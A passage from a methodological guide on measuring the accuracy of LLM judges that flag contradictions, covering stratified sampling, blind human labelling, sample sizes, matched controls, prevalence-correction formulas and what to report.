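Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) proves in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* that if three judges make independent errors, their votes on a batch of two-label questions leave only two possible sets of accuracies. A consistency panel has seven unknowns: the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Three judges can vote in eight patterns, and because the shares of those patterns must sum to 1, they provide seven independent equations. The two solutions are the same except that the labels "contradictory" and "compatible" are swapped. If the judges are known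 to be better than chance, only one solution is plausible.

Language models rarely meet the independence condition. If three judges all read privacy promises literally, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and overestimates their accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel's method can sometimes detect that the condition has failed, but recovering the true accuracies then requires pairs that people have labelled.

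## Checking the judge against human labels and reporting a rate

Checking a judge against human labels involves drawing a sample of the judged pairs, having people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, settling any disputes, and then calculating the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

The judge's prompt should be final before its answers are compared with human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises researchers to keep the examples they use to improve a judge separate from those they use to measure it. Even a small edit made after looking at where the judge and the human labels disagree fits the prompt to those examples, so the measured error rates are too low.

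### Sampling the pairs the judge didn't flag

Labeling only the flagged pairs can't measure sensitivity, because it leaves out the contradictions the judge missed. Mantravadi and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their gold labels cover only pairs that at least one of three automatic detectors had flagged, so a contradiction that all three missed couldn't lower any detector's measured sensitivity. The sensitivities they report are therefore probably too high.

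A random sample of all pairs avoids the problem but wastes labels when contradictions are rare. A better method is to sample flagged and unflagged pairs separately, then weight each group by its true size. Suppose a judge has checked 10,000 pairs:

| | All pairs | Pairs labelled | Labelled contradictory | Estimated contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 400 | 4 | 96 |

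The judge caught an estimated 240 of 336 contradictions, a sensitivity of 71%. Its false-positive rate is 160 / 9,664 = 1.7%. Without the weights, the sensitivity would wrongly come out as 120 / 124 = 97%.

Each of the four missed contradictions stands for 24 pairs, so the estimated sensitivity depends heavily on chance. If the sample had included two missed contradictions instead of four, the estimate would be 83%, and with eight it would be 56%. Dividing the unflagged pairs further by the judge's score, and labelling more of those near the cut-off, makes the estimate steadier. In a simulation with a rare category, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found that sampling by group reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

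If software chooses which pairs reach the judge, the sample should also include pairs the software discarded. *ABCD-LINK* (2025), which looks for links between related documents, did this by labelling every possible link in about 10% of two datasets. Brackin acknowledges that no stage of his privacy-policy system has had such a check.

### Labelling without seeing the verdicts

The labellers need the same criteria and context as the judge, but they shouldn't see its answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of showing GPT-4's suggestions to online workers who were assigning themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. On a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of workers who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against those of other workers who saw the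 suggestions first. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time.

Themes leave a lot of room for interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for strict contradictions, but it is still easy to avoid. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) stored a timestamped digital fingerprint of the model's labels before comparing them with people's, so any later change would be detectable. It didn't count agreement as evidence of reliability on another set, where a reviewer had seen the model's proposed labels.

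Two people should label each pair independently, then discuss the pairs they labeled differently or ask a third person to decide. Their original labels are worth keeping because the agreement between them shows how clear the criteria are.

The judge's verdicts can be useful once annotators have made their own first judgement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a model's output only at that point, and the model had found some examples that they had overlooked. Anyone who reconsiders labels this way should also recheck a random sample of pairs on which the judge and the annotators agreed, because mistakes they share will otherwise stay in the data.

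### How many labels are enough

For a random sample of m contradictory pairs and a sensitivity of s, the 95% interval extends about this far on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / m)

With 100 true contradictions and a sensitivity of 80%, that is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels:

| Labelled contradictions | Margin at 80% sensitivity |
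|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

At a base rate of 3%, finding 100 contradictions by random sampling would take about 3,300 labels. Planting contradictions requires less labeling, but they may not be typical of those that occur naturally.

General advice on sample sizes assumes that both labels are fairly common. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each group being compared, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests at least 100 test examples for an early-stage system. If 3% of pairs are contradictions, 30 random pairs would include about one, which is too few to measure sensitivity.

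### When the labels are wrong

Even a low rate of labelling errors can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 30 contradictions, and the labellers find them all but also mark 10 compatible pairs as contradictory. A perfect judge would flag only the 30 real contradictions out of the 40 labelled ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 75%.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for such errors in two datasets of news summaries. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary for anything its article didn't support, and two people reviewed cases in which at least one model disagreed with the dataset's label. When both models disagreed with the dataset, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) on one dataset and 55 of 63 (87%) on the other.

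Experts supplied the original labels, so this is a good reason to recheck apparent errors before blaming the judge. But the percentages are probably too high. The reviewers, who also wrote the paper, saw explanations from the models but none for the dataset's labels. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and each model had a vote. Still, the reviewers didn't simply defer to the models. When GPT-5 mini was the only model to disagree with the dataset, they sided with it in only 4 of 22 cases.

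A label can also record something different from what the judge was asked to assess. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in a set of source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models answered questions using the altered passages, and the same models then judged the answers against the original passages. The judges had to flag any factual error, but the label recorded only whether an answer repeated the altered fact.

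One person reviewed 25 flags that this label counted as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. For example, one answer avoided the altered fact but linked an accounting rule to the American financial regulator, when the source attributed it to another body. In two other cases the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

Although none of the 25 cases was a genuine false alarm, the true share could still be as high as about 12%. Selvam and Ghosh also chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer, so the result doesn't estimate the judges' overall false-positive rate. But a test with planted contradictions could easily also mark a judge wrong for finding a real contradiction, if a supposedly consistent document contains one that nobody planted. Reading a few dozen apparent false alarms would show how often this happens.

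### Matched controls

A judge can get a good score by relying on a shortcut, such as flagging any two similar sentences with different numbers. Matched controls test for this by changing only the fact that should decide the verdict.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* used them to test whether judges can tell that a cited internet standard is out of date. It started with 48 standards that a newer one had replaced and built four kinds of answer:

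- One cites the old standard after its replacement, which is an error.
- One cites the new standard on the same date, which is correct.
- One cites the old standard on a date before the replacement existed, which is also correct.
- One cites a different old standard that a newer document has updated but not replaced, so it is still in force.

A judge that flags every old document would catch all the errors but fail on the third kind of answer, and one open model in the pilot did almost that. The four judges in the main test mostly passed, but every update they mistook for a replacement had nearly the same title as the older document. An unplanned analysis suggests that they treated similarity between two documents as evidence of replacement.

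A judge got credit for catching an error only if it gave the right reason, which was that the standard had been replaced. Checking the reason also matters when judging consistency, because GPT-4o often flagged the right document in ContraDoc but quoted the wrong sentences.

In a set of matched controls for a consistency judge, statement A might always be "Since January 2024, the company has stored no location data."

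| Statement B | Right verdict | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2025, the company stored location data for 30 days." | Contradiction | The judge misses a direct conflict |
| "In 2023, the company stored location data for 30 days." | No contradiction | It ignores dates |
| "In 2025, the company stored purchase data for 30 days." | No contradiction | It ignores what the statements are about |
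| "In 2025, the company kept no record of where its users were." | No contradiction | It reacts to different wording |

Results for each type of error are more useful than a single average. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on choosing the better of two answers. On a set of hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 90% of the time overall, but only 59% of the time when the worse answer left out something important.

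### Correcting a measured rate

People often want to know what share of a collection is contradictory, and the share that the judge flags can be far from the truth. It combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

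Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, a judge with the sensitivity (0.787) and false-positive rate (0.297) that Tan and colleagues measured for GPT-4o flagged 32.15% of them. The formula turns that share back into the true rate:

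(0.3215 − 0.297) / (0.787 − 0.297) = 0.0245 / 0.49 = 5%

The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 0.28 instead of 0.297, the corrected rate would be about 8%. At 0.33, the corrected rate would be below zero, which is impossible and would mean that the error rates don't apply to the collection or that chance has affected the figures.

### Intervals for a corrected rate

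Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for chance in both the judged documents and the labelled ones. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, it extends this far on either side of the corrected rate:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)

Here p is the flagged share of n documents, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ contradictory documents, and f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ consistent ones. With ContraDoc's 449 contradictory and 442 consistent documents, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

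Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. The margin would be about 8 points even if the judge read an unlimited number of documents. More labelled contradictions would hardly help, because their term is multiplied by t², which is tiny when contradictions are rare. A better judge, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would reduce the margin to about 2 points with the same sample sizes.

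With a judge this inaccurate, it's better to estimate the rate from human labels alone than to correct the judge's rate. If people labelled 891 random documents from the collection itself, as many as ContraDoc contains, they could estimate a 5% rate to within about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with people's votes on chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another test. The judge can still be useful for finding contradictions.

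The formula also treats every judged item as independent. Pairs from the same document often share a statement, so one misread sentence can cause several false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with this when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. A judge compared 65,704 pairs of comments on 82 papers. The researchers then drew 82 papers at random with replacement 10,000 times, each time varying the judge's error rates, because these were estimated from small samples, and recalculating the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results gave the interval. A consistency study can resample whole documents in the same way.

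### Error rates from other material

The correction still works if contradictions are more or less common in the new collection than among the labelled pairs, as long as the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. These rates often change between collections. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked recommendations against a catalogue had an error rate of 2% on films, 8% on Yelp and 22% on Amazon.

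Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same error rates to correct two models' scores can badly distort a comparison. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 5 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent deficit to 22 to 33 points. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction formula also divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so a small gap magnifies any mismatch between the shared rates and each model's own. Someone comparing contradictions in two companies' policies, or in two models' outputs, should therefore measure the error rates separately for each.

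A method called prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by using a random labelled sample from the collection itself:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the collection − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 3.6% of the sample contradictory, while the judge flags 4.4% of the sample and 4.0% of the whole collection. The sample seems to have a slightly higher share of contradictions than the collection, so with the weight λ set to 1, the estimate is 3.6 + (4.0 − 4.4) = 3.2%. λ is smaller for a less accurate judge, and when it is 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. In Fiedler's tests, this method usually did better than the older correction, though it overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

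Arawjo recommends a correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of his simulations with a kappa of 0.81, statistical tests on the raw verdicts still found a difference between identical groups about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a less strict rule that Pinterest uses when estimating how often users see content that breaks its policies. Pinterest applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

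A flagged share of zero isn't reassuring if the judge misses most contradictions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that caught about 20% of the known types of fault in a customer-facing system. A judge with a 20% chance of catching each contradiction would miss all five in a collection of five about a third of the time.

### What to report

Readers can interpret a contradiction rate only if they know how the researchers obtained it. A report should include:

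- the standard of contradiction, strict or pragmatic, with the full criteria
- the complete prompt, the context given with each pair, and any filter that selected the pairs
- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs
- how the researchers drew the labelled sample, who labelled it, whether they had seen the verdicts, how often they agreed and how they settled disputes
- the sensitivity and false-positive rate, with the counts behind them and their intervals
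- the number of runs per pair, how the researchers combined the verdicts, and how many replies they couldn't read
- the flagged share and the corrected rate, with the method of correction and an interval

Small changes to the prompt or model version can have large effects. When Commey added general-purpose rules to a prompt for answering questions with citations, Qwen 2.5 7B went from passing 26 of 30 tests to passing 9. After any such change, the judge should be tested on the labelled pairs again.

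For the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example, the main result might read:

> The judge flagged 400 of 10,000 pairs (4.0%) in one run, using the strict standard. Two people who hadn't seen the verdicts labelled 200 flagged and 400 unflagged pairs, chosen at random within each group. After weighting, we estimate that 3.4% of all pairs are contradictory (95% interval 2.4% to 4.3%). The judge's estimated sensitivity was 71% and its false-positive rate was 1.7%. The sensitivity is uncertain because the sample included only four contradictions that the judge missed.
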